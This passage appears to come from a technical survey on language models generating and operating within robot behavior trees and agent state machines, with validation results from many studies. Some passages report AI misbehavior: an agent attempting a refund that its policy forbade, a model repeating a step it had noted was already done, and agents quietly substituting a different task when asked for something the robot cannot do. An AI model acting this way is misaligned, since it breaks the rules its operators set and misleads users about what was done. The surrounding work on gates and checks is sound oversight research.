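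A formula that looks correct can also leave out part of the request. Suppose a customer asks for yogurt, or coffee if there is no yogurt. If the formula only joins the two with "or", OBTEA first tries the one with the lower action cost, and the customer may get coffee even when there is yogurt.

Styrud and colleagues also use the model when an action fails. The model receives the error message, a description of the scene and a list of possible conditions, and selects the missing precondition. The planner adds this condition to the tree and extends the tree by backward chaining. In one scenario, a robot has to put a test tube into a centrifuge and gets the error "No collision free path found". The model selects the condition that the centrifuge is open. It selected the correct condition in all ten runs of each of the ten scenarios.

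If the delivery robot's author had forgotten that "deliver" requires an open door, this method could probably add the condition after the first failed trip. The new branch stays in the tree, so the robot doesn't need to call the model again for the same problem. But a wrong precondition would stay too, and the robot now runs a different tree from the one the approver accepted. Styrud and colleagues include formal verification only as an optional step. Their tests involved at most a few dozen objects and conditions, and they did not study cases where the robot lacks a skill it needs.

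These systems are far more restricted than ones in which a language model writes the whole plan. The model can pick a wrong goal or condition, but the planner arranges the branches.

### The labor and the errors of describing actions

Someone still has to describe the actions. Styrud and colleagues say this takes substantial engineering effort and that some information is always missing. In *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent*, Salfity, Anderson and Pryor (2026) also object to the need for expert modeling, and they have a language model write the tree itself.

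A small omission in the action descriptions can ruin a plan. If the delivery robot's author leaves the "makes false" column empty, the planner finds no conflict between holding a parcel and having an empty gripper, so it leaves the parcel branch to the left of the door branch. The robot then picks up the parcel, puts it down to open the door, detects that it has no parcel, and picks it up again, without ever reaching the door.

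In *CABTO*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models draft the action descriptions. They require the descriptions to be complete, meaning that the planner can solve every task with them, and consistent, meaning that each description matches what the skill actually does. Across seven sets of simulated tasks, GPT-4o's first drafts were complete in 50 percent of trials. When the planner reported which tasks it could not solve, the rate rose to 90 percent.

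The models also wrote the control code for the skills, but had more trouble making it work consistently. Even with feedback and up to three attempts, "open" worked in only 4 of 10 trials and "pick" in 7. A planner that assumes "open" always works can prove that its tree reaches the goal, but the robot will often fail to open the door. Retrying helps if the failures are due to chance, but not if the handle is the wrong shape for the gripper.

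Cai and colleagues then gave a model faulty descriptions, together with images from before and after the failed action. It restored a missing "container is open" in 8 of 10 trials. It corrected only 4 of 10 when the description failed to remove an object from its old place, which is the same kind of error as the empty column above. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes in the descriptions, but that alone would not make the skills more reliable.

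Another approach is to learn the descriptions from what the skills do. *SkillWrapper* (2025) groups successful runs of a skill by their effects and infers each group's preconditions from the situations in which its runs began.

Action descriptions are most worth writing when many goals share them. In the café, 6 kinds of action and 8 kinds of condition were enough for all 100 requests. The planner combined them with 80 objects to produce 1,269 possible actions. For a delivery robot with one fixed goal, describing four actions takes almost as much work as writing the 14-node tree by hand.

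The hand-written tree depends on the same facts about doors and grippers but leaves them unstated. With a table of descriptions, a tester can start each skill in a situation that meets its requirements and compare the result with the table. A few timed runs of "fetch parcel" from an open door would reveal the spring.

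## Having a language model write the plan

A language model can write a whole behavior tree from a request in ordinary language, without a planner or a table of what each action requires and changes. This saves work, but nothing guarantees that the tree will reach the goal. The usual safeguard is a program that checks each generated tree before the robot runs it.

In *Robot Behavior-Tree-Based Task Generation with Large Language Models*, Cao and Lee (2023) prompted general models to write behavior trees. In 2024, LLM-BRAIn and BTGenBot instead used 7-billion-parameter models that had been fine-tuned (trained further) on example trees.

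### From a request to a checked tree

Suppose an operator tells the delivery robot to take parcels to room 12 and to recharge whenever its battery is low. Recent systems turn a request like this into a tree in roughly seven steps:

1. A developer describes each skill: its name, its parameters with their permitted values, and what success, failure and running mean for it.
2. The developer lists the control nodes that the model may use.
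3. The model receives both lists and the request, often with an example tree.
4. A parser reads the model's output and rejects it if it is not well-formed XML or JSON, two common text formats for structured data.
5. A validator compares every node, skill and parameter with the lists.
6. If there are errors, the program returns them to the model and asks for a new tree, up to a fixed number of times.
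7. The robot runs the tree only if it has passed.

Steps 4 and 5 make up static validation, so called because it examines the tree without running it. Both are ordinary programs, so the same tree always gets the same result. For the delivery robot, the lists could be:

| | Permitted names | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Control nodes | ReactiveSequence, ReactiveFallback | none |
| Conditions | BatteryLow, HoldingParcel | none |
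| Actions | Recharge, FetchParcel | none |
| Action | Deliver | room, from room_1 to room_20 |

The developer leaves out BehaviorTree.CPP's plain Sequence and Fallback because they have memory, and the robot would not check its battery again during a delivery. The battery monitor keeps "BatteryLow" true until the charge reaches 90 percent. A correct tree then looks like this in the library's XML:

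```
<root BTCPP_format="4">
  <BehaviorTree ID="Delivery">
    <ReactiveFallback>
      <ReactiveSequence>
        <BatteryLow/>
        <Recharge/>
      </ReactiveSequence>
      <ReactiveSequence>
        <ReactiveFallback>
          <HoldingParcel/>
          <FetchParcel/>
        </ReactiveFallback>
        <Deliver room="room_12"/>
      </ReactiveSequence>
    </ReactiveFallback>
  </BehaviorTree>
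</root>
```

A weaker model might write this instead:

```
<root BTCPP_format="4">
  <BehaviorTree ID="Delivery">
    <Fallback>
      <ReactiveSequence>
        <BatteryLow/>
        <Recharge until="full"/>
      </ReactiveSequence>
      <ReactiveSequence>
        <CallElevator/>
        <Deliver room="room_21"/>
      </ReactiveSequence>
    </Fallback>
  </BehaviorTree>
</root>
```

The XML is well formed, so the parser accepts it, but the validator finds four errors:

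| In the tree | Message to the model |
|---|---|
| Fallback | node not permitted, use ReactiveSequence or ReactiveFallback |
| until="full" | Recharge takes no parameters |
| CallElevator | no such skill |
| room_21 | room must be between room_1 and room_20 |

The robot also never fetches a parcel, a fifth error that the validator does not detect. If the model corrects the two names, removes the extra parameter and deletes "CallElevator", the new tree will pass validation, but the robot will drive to room 12 without a parcel.

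### Getting the format right

Language models often get the format wrong, so their plans cannot be evaluated. In *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026), models wrote behavior trees for swarms of simple robots. The prompt contained an instruction to write only XML, the complete list of permitted actions and conditions, an XML skeleton, and the user's command. The parser rejected non-XML answers, malformed XML, and trees with missing parts or unlisted nodes.

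After comparing eleven open models, they fine-tuned Falcon3, which has 10 billion parameters, on 2,063 synthetic pairs of commands and trees. The table shows the percentage of trees that the parser accepted for 50 new commands:

| Example trees in the prompt | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 72 |
| One | 86 | 92 |
| Two | 94 | 98 |

A single example in the prompt helped more than fine-tuning on two thousand pairs. But these percentages only measure whether the parser accepted the trees. Majeed and Majid's other scores measured how closely each tree's text resembled a reference tree, which is a poor guide to behavior. A tree with "room_12" instead of "room_2" is almost identical to the correct one but sends the parcel to the wrong person.

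Another approach is to prevent format errors while the model writes. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026) multiplies the model's probability for each possible next token by an estimate of how likely the finished text is to fit the format. Every output then parses into valid actions, but the plan may still place an object before grasping it or stop before reaching the goal. *Meta-Ctrl* therefore adds constraints on the preconditions and order of whole actions and on the goal. Someone has to supply these constraints, much as they would for a planner.

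Forcing a model to follow the format can also make its plans worse. In *ORDER*, Sathi and Tiwari (2026) trained small models on the rules of an invented world in which a robot has to pick up objects in a safe order. The models answered questions about the rules well, but almost none of their trees were valid until they were fine-tuned on 424 pairs of requests and trees. Adding the full rules to the prompt then made the models go back to writing prose, and the share of valid trees fell to zero. A shorter summary of the relevant rules fixed this, sometimes combined with a fixed opening for the XML. Enforcing the grammar at every token made the trees worse.

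After fine-tuning, the small models put 85 percent of object pairs in the right order without looking anything up. GPT-4.1, an older general model, ordered 61 percent correctly with access to the rules, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Invalid trees counted as zero in these scores. A team whose robot follows unusual local rules may therefore need to train a model on both the rules and the tree format.

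### A contract supplied by the robot

The person giving the instruction often doesn't know which skills the robot has, so Salfity and colleagues keep that information on the robot. A coding agent (a language model that can write code and call tools) first requests a "contract" from the robot's server, which contains the skills and their parameters, the permitted control nodes, and optional templates for common patterns. The agent can also get the names of rooms and objects, but not the objects' locations. It submits its tree to the same server, which either runs the tree or returns the errors. The agent has up to five retries and can't change the skills' code.

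They tested this on 110 tasks in a simulated home. Sixty covered five patterns, such as picking up bread from the pantry or searching several places for it, and the other fifty varied the wording. They compared Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial model, with Gemma 4, a smaller open model with 31 billion parameters that ran on a local computer:

| Model | Templates | First tree valid, 60 tasks | Succeeded, 60 tasks | First tree valid, 50 reworded tasks | Succeeded, 50 reworded tasks |
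|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | no | 59 | 56 | 49 | 45 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | yes | 60 | 58 | 50 | 48 |
| Gemma 4 | no | 51 | 30 | 46 | 25 |
| Gemma 4 | yes | 54 | 50 | 45 | 41 |

Without templates, Gemma wrote a valid first tree for 51 of the 60 tasks but completed only 30. It completed 11 of the 12 simple tasks, such as going to the pantry and picking up the bread. It failed all 12 tasks in which the robot had to search one place, then another, and put the object somewhere else. These tasks need a fallback, such as trying the fridge if the bread isn't in the pantry, and Gemma could not reliably build one from the skill list.

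One of the templates contains this fallback, with blanks for the object and the places. With templates, Gemma completed 7 of the 12 tasks of this type and 50 of the 60 overall. These results are partly due to the developer who wrote the templates, since the model no longer had to work out the hardest part of the control flow.

The two models, with and without templates, made 440 attempts. The first tree was invalid in 26 of them. Retries produced a valid tree in 12 of these cases but not in the other 14. Another 73 attempts failed even though their trees were valid. In 56 of these, the simulator reported a failure, error or timeout, often because of faulty logic, such as trying to grasp an object while already holding one. In the other 17, the tree ran to the end without achieving the goal. Static validation therefore stopped only about one in six of the attempts that ended in failure.

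Salfity and colleagues also tried 14 tasks on a real wheeled robot running Nav2, with trees written in BehaviorTree.CPP's XML. The tasks ranged from driving to one place to patrolling a hallway and facing each person the robot met. The first tree was invalid in only three of 56 attempts, and the next tree was valid each time. A person judged success and gave half marks for small departures from the request, such as spinning continuously instead of panning back and forth. Without templates, Sonnet scored 14 out of 14 and Gemma scored 13.5.

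Templates did not help on the real robot. On the four longest missions, Sonnet scored 4 without them and 2.5 with them. The researchers suggest that these templates, written for a different set of skills, were less useful than those for the simulated home. With so few tasks, the drop could also be due to chance.

Fetching the contract and writing a tree took 50 to 70 seconds with Sonnet and more than two minutes with Gemma. In preliminary tests, an agent that already had the contract wrote the tree in 5 to 10 seconds. A minute's delay matters little if the robot will use the plan all day, but it is a long wait for someone who wants one parcel moved.

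### A small model trained on trees

*BTGenBot-2* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a robot without an internet connection. The researchers started with 570 trees from open-source robotics projects. GPT-4o-mini wrote variants of them in two rounds, keeping the same actions and conditions, and then described each variant in words. This gave 5,204 pairs of descriptions and trees. The researchers checked only a sample by eye, and any wrong description they missed would teach the model to write the wrong tree for a request.

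They then tested the model on 52 simulated tasks, 32 in navigation and 20 in handling objects. Each model received the task description and the list of actions, with or without one example tree. The table shows how many tasks succeeded:

| Model | No example | One example |
|---|---|---|
| BTGenBot-2 | 44 | 48 |
| BTGenBot-2 with error recovery | 47 | 51 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 37 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 34 | 44 |
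| Claude Opus 4.1 with error recovery | 40 | 46 |

Without an example, the small model, BTGenBot-2, led GPT-5 only on the 16 hardest tasks, where it completed 12 and GPT-5 completed five. Each model completed 32 of the other 36. With one example, Opus 4.1 completed all 36 easier tasks and BTGenBot-2 completed 34, but BTGenBot-2 completed 14 of the hardest tasks and Opus 4.1 completed eight. Many of the hardest tasks involved unfamiliar actions or recovery from faults.

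Newer models have superseded both GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, so these results are a poor guide to how current general models would compare. The small model's low computing requirements are likely to remain an advantage. On a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, it took 5 to 11 seconds to write each tree without an example. On two real robots, it completed 17 of the 18 easy tasks, and all 18 with error recovery.

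Error recovery combines a static validator with a second program that can have the model rewrite a failing branch during execution. The study didn't test the two separately, so the static validator's share of the improvement is unknown. With recovery and no example in the prompt, every tree had valid XML and used only permitted actions, but five of the 52 tasks failed.

### Trees or state machines as output

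Most of this work uses behavior trees, partly because BehaviorTree.CPP reads them from a text file. Ratnayake and colleagues note that most state-machine libraries instead define states and transitions in program code. In their system, Fabric, the model writes an XML plan and a program turns it into states linked by events such as "succeeded" and "failed".

They compared Fabric with the tree prompts from the first BTGenBot on five navigation tasks. The easiest was to drive to one point, and the hardest was to visit four points with four alternatives in case some were unreachable. Each model made ten attempts per task with each prompt, and three people judged the plans with the help of a simulator. The table shows how many of 50 plans were fully correct:

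| Model | State machine, no example | Tree, no example | State machine, one example | Tree, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31 | 0 | 49 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45 | 0 | 46 (of 49) | 50 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 13 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 126 of 150 | 13 of 150 | 145 of 149 | 150 of 150 |

Ratnayake and colleagues conclude that state machines are simpler for language models to reason about, but their results with one example in the prompt suggest that the models mainly lacked information about the tree format. Without an example, GPT-4o failed all ten attempts to write a tree for driving to a single point, which requires almost no control flow. With one example, it made no mistakes even on the hardest task. Fabric's prompt describes its XML elements and skills, and the researchers partly credit these descriptions for its success. A fairer test would describe both formats in equal detail.

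Fabric's plans also look more like trees than like the delivery robot's transition table. The model places skills inside blocks for sequences, recovery and parallel execution, and the program computes the transitions. The study therefore doesn't show how well a model can write dozens of transitions itself.

Two older models that ran locally, CodeLlama and LlamaChat, did badly with both formats. They wrote 40 correct state machines and 51 correct trees in 400 attempts each. When Fabric's prompt included an example, CodeLlama returned the example, perhaps because the prompt was too long for it.

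A team that needs a state machine could also have the model write a tree and then convert it. *Towards An LLM-Driven Unified Conversion Framework for BT and FSM* (2026) proposes using a language model to convert in either direction. An ordinary program can do the conversion exactly, but a tree that imitates a state machine is hard to read, and a language model might produce a clearer one. The result would need its own check, since the model could change the behavior.

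When a current model has a good example in its prompt, the choice between behavior trees and state machines should probably depend on who will read and change the plan.

### Trees from images

Some requests, such as "pick up the left cylinder", make sense only to someone who can see the scene. In *Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision*, Adami, Tubaldo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Pixtral, a 12-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. The fine-tuned model receives a photo, a request, a list of the robot's skills and the labels of the objects on the table, and it writes a behavior tree in JSON. A separate system tracks each object's position.

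The training data came entirely from simulation. A program generated 10,000 tabletop scenes, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote a request and a matching tree for each. The researchers then tested the models on 20 new requests with photos of real tables:

| Model | Tasks completed (percent) |
|---|---|
| Pixtral, original | 0 |
| Pixtral, fine-tuned, no example | 100 |
| GPT-5, no example | 0 |
| GPT-5, one example | 80 |
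| Gemini 3 Flash, no example | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, one example | 100 |

As in the navigation study, most of the improvement in general models came from one example. Given the list of skills but no example of the exact format, GPT-5 and Gemini described the plan in prose. When told to use JSON, they often gave control nodes a "name" field, which the robot's parser rejects.

The trees for pick-and-place and stacking also ran unchanged on two different robot arms, because both arms offered the same basic actions, such as moving to a position and closing the gripper.

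Adami and colleagues also trained 17 other versions of the model with different settings. One of them always wrote valid JSON, but each tree contained fields that the robot's parser did not accept, and no task succeeded. A validator therefore has to check each field as well as the syntax.

### Which errors validation catches

The errors in these studies fall into four groups:

| Error | Delivery robot example | Does static validation catch it? |
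|---|---|---|
| Malformed output | a missing closing tag, or an explanation before the XML | yes |
| Invented skill, object or parameter | "CallElevator", "room_21" | yes, if the validator has a complete list of names and values |
| Wrong control flow | delivering without fetching a parcel | only if someone has written a rule for it |
| Wrong goal | taking the parcel to room 2 instead of room 12 | no |

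Malformed output is the easiest failure to deal with, because the parser can locate the error. If a model keeps producing it, more retries may not help, and the model needs an example or fine-tuning. In the simulated home, Gemma with templates wrote invalid first trees for six of the 60 tasks and corrected none of them.

Invented names are just as easy to find if the lists cover objects and places as well as skills. Adami and colleagues asked their model for a tree that would put a black object on a white one, in a scene that had neither. The model wrote a well-formed tree with the made-up labels "black_cylinder_0" and "white_cube_1". Checking the labels against the list of objects would have caught both. The researchers ran this check on their training data and found two wrong labels in 10,000 trees.

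For new trees, they argue that the robot is safe anyway, because its first check on a nonexistent object will fail and the tree will stop. This is probably true if the movement skill also rejects unknown labels. But their trees often put the check and the movement under one parallel node, which ticks both, so a failed check may not prevent the movement from starting. It would be safer to reject a tree that refers to a nonexistent object before it runs.

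Wrong control flow is harder to catch because every name in the tree is valid. If the model puts the delivery robot's charging branch to the right of the parcel branch, the robot will charge only when the parcel branch fails. The tree still passes the validator because it has the same nine nodes as the correct tree. Adami and colleagues found a similar error when they replaced the gripper in the skill list with a suction cup. The model used the new skill names correctly but turned on the suction while the arm was still in its home position, far from any object.

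A developer can write extra rules for known dangers. For the delivery robot, a rule could require every "Deliver" to come after a check for a parcel in the same sequence. For cases where one object is stacked on another, Sathi and Tiwari count how often a tree includes a check that the lower object is accessible. They point out that this check may test the wrong object. Such rules can also reject good trees that do the same thing in a different way. Finding control-flow errors in general requires a program that follows the tree through the situations that can arise, as a model checker does.

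A tree can have sound control flow and still not do what the user wanted. Adami and colleagues asked their model to swap two cylinders. The robot has one arm, so it needs to put one cylinder aside first. The training data contained no such task, and the model wrote a tree that moved the green cylinder to the yellow one's position while the yellow one was still there. A validator can't detect this error, because the tree doesn't contain the request. Detecting it requires a separate statement of the goal, such as a formula, or a person who knows what the user meant.

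Requests are often incomplete. Someone who asks a robot to greet visitors rarely says how close it should come. Berenz and colleagues therefore also developed their greeting behavior in six steps, adding one requirement at a time, such as staying near a given place or going to the charger when the battery is low. Each time, the agent extended a working program without major restructuring. A user can watch the robot after each step and correct a misunderstanding before adding the next requirement.

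Static validation also assumes that the model can't write its own skills. If it can, as in the experiments by Berenz and colleagues, checking names shows only that the leaves exist. If a plan required "CallElevator", the model could write a function with that name, and the tree would pass validation whether or not the function called an elevator.

### Requests beyond the robot's skills

Sometimes the right answer is not a tree at all. Salfity and colleagues gave each model ten requests that the robot could not carry out, such as counting objects, speaking, or following someone continuously. They counted a success only if the agent did not attempt a tree:

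| Robot | Sonnet 4.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated home robot | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Real wheeled robot | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

With ten requests, the difference between five and seven refusals could easily be chance. Both models failed to refuse at least three of the ten, which is a high rate for a robot that takes instructions from the public.

In most of these cases, the agent wrote a valid tree for a similar task that the robot could do. When asked to call the elevator, for example, it had the robot drive there and wait. The validator accepts this tree because driving and waiting are both permitted, and the user might not realize for some time that nobody has called the elevator. One tree from Gemma referred to places and objects that didn't exist, which a validator can catch. When asked to have the robot find out a person's name, the agents answered as if the user were talking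 to them.

Retries can make this problem worse. If the validator returns only "no such skill", the model can clear the error by substituting another skill or deleting the node. A developer could reduce this risk by adding "cannot do this" to the permitted answers, with a field for the missing skill. The program would then show that answer to the user instead of requesting another tree. None of these studies tested these changes.

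Majeed and Majid use a classifier to reject commands that are unsafe or unrelated to the swarm before the tree-writing model receives them. They did not measure how often the classifier was right. A general classifier would probably let through a harmless request that the robot cannot carry out, such as calling the elevator, because recognizing the problem requires knowing what that robot can do.

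Salfity and colleagues suggest having the agent summarize its tree in plain language before the robot runs it, although they did not test this. A summary such as "I will drive to the elevator and wait" would reveal the substitution. But if the model writes the summary from the request instead of the tree, it may describe what the user wanted and hide the error. To avoid this, an ordinary program could build the summary from the tree itself, using one fixed phrase for each skill.

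The model can also have a much smaller role. In *Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models* (Chekam, Pastor-Martinez and colleagues, 2025), developers build the tree and the model only selects which of its behaviors to activate, such as following a person. If no behavior or command fits the request, the system tells the user. In tests with real robots, the system was right about 94 percent of the time, from understanding the command to carrying it out. The model can't get the control flow wrong because it doesn't write any, but it can still choose the wrong behavior, and users can't ask for a new combination of skills. This may be enough for the delivery robot if its requests differ only in the destination, since the model then only has to fill in the room number in a tree that someone has already approved.

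## Using state machines and trees to structure language-model agents

Developers can also use state machines and behavior trees to control software agents that act by calling tools, which are functions that search a database, send a message or make a payment. In a ReAct agent, the language model decides after every step which tool to call next and when the task is finished. Developers can instead write a state machine or behavior tree in advance, which leaves the model fewer of these decisions.

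### Three ways to divide the decisions

| Design | Ordinary code decides | The model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed transitions | when to leave a state and where to go next | what to write and which tools to call inside the state |
| Chosen transitions | which transitions each state permits | which permitted transition to take, and the work inside the state |
| Decisions at the leaves of a tree | the order of the steps and whether each one succeeded | the values of a few named fields, each from a short list |

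Real systems often mix these designs, for example by using fixed transitions everywhere except at one difficult branch.

### An agent that issues refunds

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle refund requests. Its state machine has five states:

| From | To | When |
|---|---|---|
| identify customer | check policy | the shop's database confirms that the customer placed the order |
| identify customer | close | three attempts have failed |
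| check policy | ask for approval | the model judges that the policy allows the refund |
| check policy | close | the model judges that it does not |
| ask for approval | pay | an employee approves |
| ask for approval | close | an employee refuses |
| pay | close | the payment system confirms the refund |

An approver can see from the table that the agent never pays without approval, because only one row leads to "pay" and it requires an employee's consent. This holds whatever the model writes, as long as the code enforces the table. The payment tool must work only in the "pay" state, and the approval must come from a button that the employee presses, not from the model's report that somebody agreed. The code should also store the approved order, amount and payment method and pass exactly these to the payment tool, so that the model can't pay 200 euros when the employee approved 20.

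The table doesn't show whether the model judged the policy correctly. Suppose the shop refunds damaged goods, and a customer sends a photo of a scratched lamp. The employee may notice if the model wrongly accepts the scratch as damage, but if the model wrongly rejects a valid claim, the machine goes straight to "close" and no employee sees the case.

Some parts of a policy don't need the model's judgement. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks each tool call against formal rules before the call runs. One rule requires a refund to go to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to PayPal, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make it although its instructions contained the rule. With the check in place, the agent refused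 and passed the case to a person. Across the whole evaluation, the checks raised Sonnet's compliance from 77.4 to 100 percent, and the share of tasks it completed within the policy from 71.8 to 75.2 percent.

Formal rules can have gaps too. The printed version of the refund rule accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its name, so another check has to confirm that the card belongs to the customer.

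The "pay" state also has to handle replies that don't match what happened. If the payment system issues a refund but the connection drops before it can confirm, an agent that tries again will pay twice. For such cases, *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes checking whether the first attempt took effect before retrying. An approver can't tell from the refund table whether the agent does this, because the row from "pay" to "close" is the same either way.

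A customer may also make several requests in one chat, and each request needs its own current state. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), code stores these states, while a model reads each new message and works out where each request now is in the workflow.

### Stages of work and the text inside them

The refund agent's five states are stages of work and leave out most of what influences the agent's next step. *StateFlow* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the origin of much of this work, defines an agent with a finite set of states but an infinite set of possible messages. A snapshot of the running agent consists of its current state and all the messages so far, including prompts, model answers and tool results. Two refund agents can both be in "check policy" and reach opposite verdicts because their conversations differ.

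A limit on the length of the text makes the number of snapshots finite, but far too large to list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible texts of 1,000 tokens.

An approver can still treat the model like a leaf whose code nobody has read, and assume that it may give any permitted answer at any time. Under this assumption, the plan guarantees that no payment is made without approval, but not that the model's verdict follows the policy. Testing the model on past cases can show how often its verdicts are right, but it can't cover every conversation.

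### Code that fixes the transitions

In StateFlow, each state has its own instructions for the model and its own tools. Code usually chooses the next state by looking for certain text in the latest result, such as "Error". If the results vary too much for this, a developer can have a model choose instead. A limit on the number of transitions prevents endless loops.

For questions about a database, Wu and colleagues used six states. The agent starts by listing the tables, then inspects the relevant ones, writes a query, checks the result and ends. If the database returns an error, the code moves the agent to an error state, where the model looks at the tables again. The table shows results on 1,034 questions:

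| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo: success | Cost | GPT-4 Turbo: success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 50.7% | $17.70 | 60.2% | $147 |
| ReAct with the better workflow in its prompt | 57.7% | $18.10 | 57.9% | $141 |
| StateFlow | 63.7% | $3.82 | 69.3% | $36 |

With GPT-3.5 Turbo, about half of StateFlow's improvement over ReAct came from describing a better workflow to the model, without any state machine. With GPT-4 Turbo, the description alone didn't help. StateFlow costs less mainly because its prompts are shorter. ReAct's prompt had 2,043 tokens, which the model had to process again at every call, while StateFlow's longest instruction had 400.

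Removing the state for inspecting tables lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate by 5.9 percentage points, and removing the error state lowered it by 4.9. Removing the final check lowered it by only 1.5 points, perhaps because the same model wrote the query and checked the result.

StateFlow also raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate in a text-based household game from 55.5 to 83.3 percent. Most of the remaining failures occurred in the state for finding and picking up an object. The model chose the wrong location, took the wrong object, or went back and forth between the same places. A state machine can require the agent to find an apple before heating it, but it doesn't specify where the apple is.

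*STAGE* (2026) uses fixed coordination for retail, telecom and banking procedures, with a model reasoning inside each step. *Beyond IVR* (2026) represents customer-support procedures as graphs whose transitions depend on tool outputs, such as whether a risk level is acceptable. Such a transition is as reliable as the tool, unlike the refund agent's transition out of "check policy", which is only as reliable as the model.

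### Letting the model choose a permitted transition

*SHERPA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses hierarchical state machines in which either a rule or the model selects the next transition. The model receives the current state, the recent history and the list of permitted transitions. If only one transition is possible, the code takes it without calling the model.

One state machine answers questions about a scene, such as how many metal objects would remain if the spheres were removed. The language model first classifies the question. For a counting question, it lists the matching objects, and ordinary code counts them.

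The researchers compared SHERPA with prompting the same five models directly:

| Task | Models that improved | Average change, all five models |
|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | 4 of 5 | +2.4 points |
| Naming the classes in a software design | 5 of 5 | +6.6 points |
| Answering questions about scenes | 3 of 5 | +1.1 points |

GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested, got slightly worse at writing functions and answering questions when guided by a state machine. SHERPA's developers, Chen and colleagues, suggest that larger models already handled these tasks well without one. They had also designed the state machines using smaller models, which may have favored those models.

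The design of the state machine also affects the number of model calls. For writing functions, one machine generated new tests after every failed attempt, while another kept the original tests. The second needed about half as many calls and performed about as well.

*MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) lets the model choose transitions in a much longer task, running engineering simulations that calculate, for example, the stress in a loaded beam. For each step of a simulation, the model writes a script in one state, verifies the result in another, and corrects errors in a third. Other states are for consulting an engineer and for recovering when the agent itself fails. To leave a state, the model names the next one, and the surrounding program, called the harness, checks that the transition is permitted.

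The transitions also keep the model's input short. Whenever the agent enters the writing, verifying or correcting state afresh, the harness discards the conversation and builds a new prompt containing the current state, the plan for the current step and an inventory of what the agent has built. Earlier work stays in files that the model can open. Each new prompt had about 11,000 tokens, and the input never exceeded 55,000, even in a run with 1,144 model calls.

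With Claude Sonnet 4.5, 16 of 18 runs produced a result within 10 percent of the reference value. In one failed run, two steps used different units. The agent discovered this only when it extracted the results, and its repair damaged the simulation. In the other failed run, the agent reported a stress with the right magnitude but the wrong sign. The agent missed the error in its own checks, and so did the reviewer, a stronger model standing in for an engineer. The state machine worked as designed in both runs, but it relied on the model to recognize a wrong result.

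Lei and colleagues did not test the same agent without the state machine or with a conversation history that keeps growing, so their results show that the method keeps the input short, but not how much it helps the agent succeed.

### Small decisions at the leaves of a tree

Kelley (2024), in *Behavior Trees Enable Structured Programming of Language Model Agents*, made an early case for combining language models with ordinary code in a behavior tree, and built a Python library, Dendron, for doing so. Wake and Wagle (2026), in *SharedKV-BT*, give the model much less freedom. Each node has a few fields, and the model fills each one from a fixed list of candidates. In a simulated grocery-sorting task, the model picks up an object by choosing which one to take and whether to grasp it directly, grasp it at an angle, or reset and try again.

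The model doesn't write an answer. Instead, a program calculates how probable the model considers each candidate. For a candidate c with m tokens t₁, …, tₘ, the score is

s(c) = (1/m) Σⱼ log P(tⱼ | x, p, t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁),

where x is the task description with the current situation, and p is the prompt for the field. Dividing by m reduces the advantage of short names. The program selects the highest-scoring candidate for each field. All candidates share the description x, so the model processes it once and reuses the stored result, known as a KV cache. This made decisions 2.36 to 4.15 times faster than having the model generate one of the same candidates token by token.

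The researchers tested a small model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on 120 saved decisions and in 30 complete runs with four objects each:

| Candidates and method | Correct decisions, of 120 | Completed runs, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Current node only, scored | 113 | 18 |
| All nodes, scored | 90 | 0 |
| Current node only, generated token by token | 68 | 0 |

When the model could choose from every node's candidates, it kept selecting a grasping skill after it had picked up the object. Hiding the irrelevant candidates prevented this. Wake and Wagle point out that filtering one long list would work as well, so the improvement doesn't depend on the tree format.

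The tree also uses an external check, rather than the model's own report, to decide whether a step has succeeded. In 10 of 15 saved situations from a block-stacking task, accepting the model's report would have ended the task too early. Similarly, the refund agent would close a case only when the payment system has a record of the refund.

A fixed list of options is a problem when none of them is right. Wake and Wagle added an "abstain" option and tested it on 60 cases, 30 of which had no valid answer. The model abstained in 28 of those 30, but chose the right answer in only 17 of the other 30. A refund agent with the options "allowed", "not allowed" and "send to an employee" might likewise send many routine cases to employees. Changing the order of the options also affected the number of correct pick-up decisions, which ranged from 90 to 113 out of 120 across seven orders.

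Most of these tests involved simulated robots, but the system also completed all 12 runs on three simple Windows tasks, such as starting a timer.

### Showing the state or enforcing it

Developers could also just tell the model which stage it has reached. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested how well this works. In their simulated projects, a user requests steps out of order, cancels some and asks for others again. The agent has to carry out each permitted step once and refuse the rest. The table shows results for Qwen3-235B without reasoning before each turn:

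| What the agent receives | Projects without an error |
|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% |
| An accurate checklist as well | 55% |
| An instruction each turn, such as "already done" | 84% |
| The instruction, plus a gate that blocks forbidden actions | 98% |

In one case, the model noted that the checklist marked a step as done, then repeated the step anyway. Similarly, a refund agent could read "approval pending" in its prompt and still call the payment tool unless code blocks the call. When the model reasoned before each turn, the results with the instruction and with the code gate no longer differed significantly.

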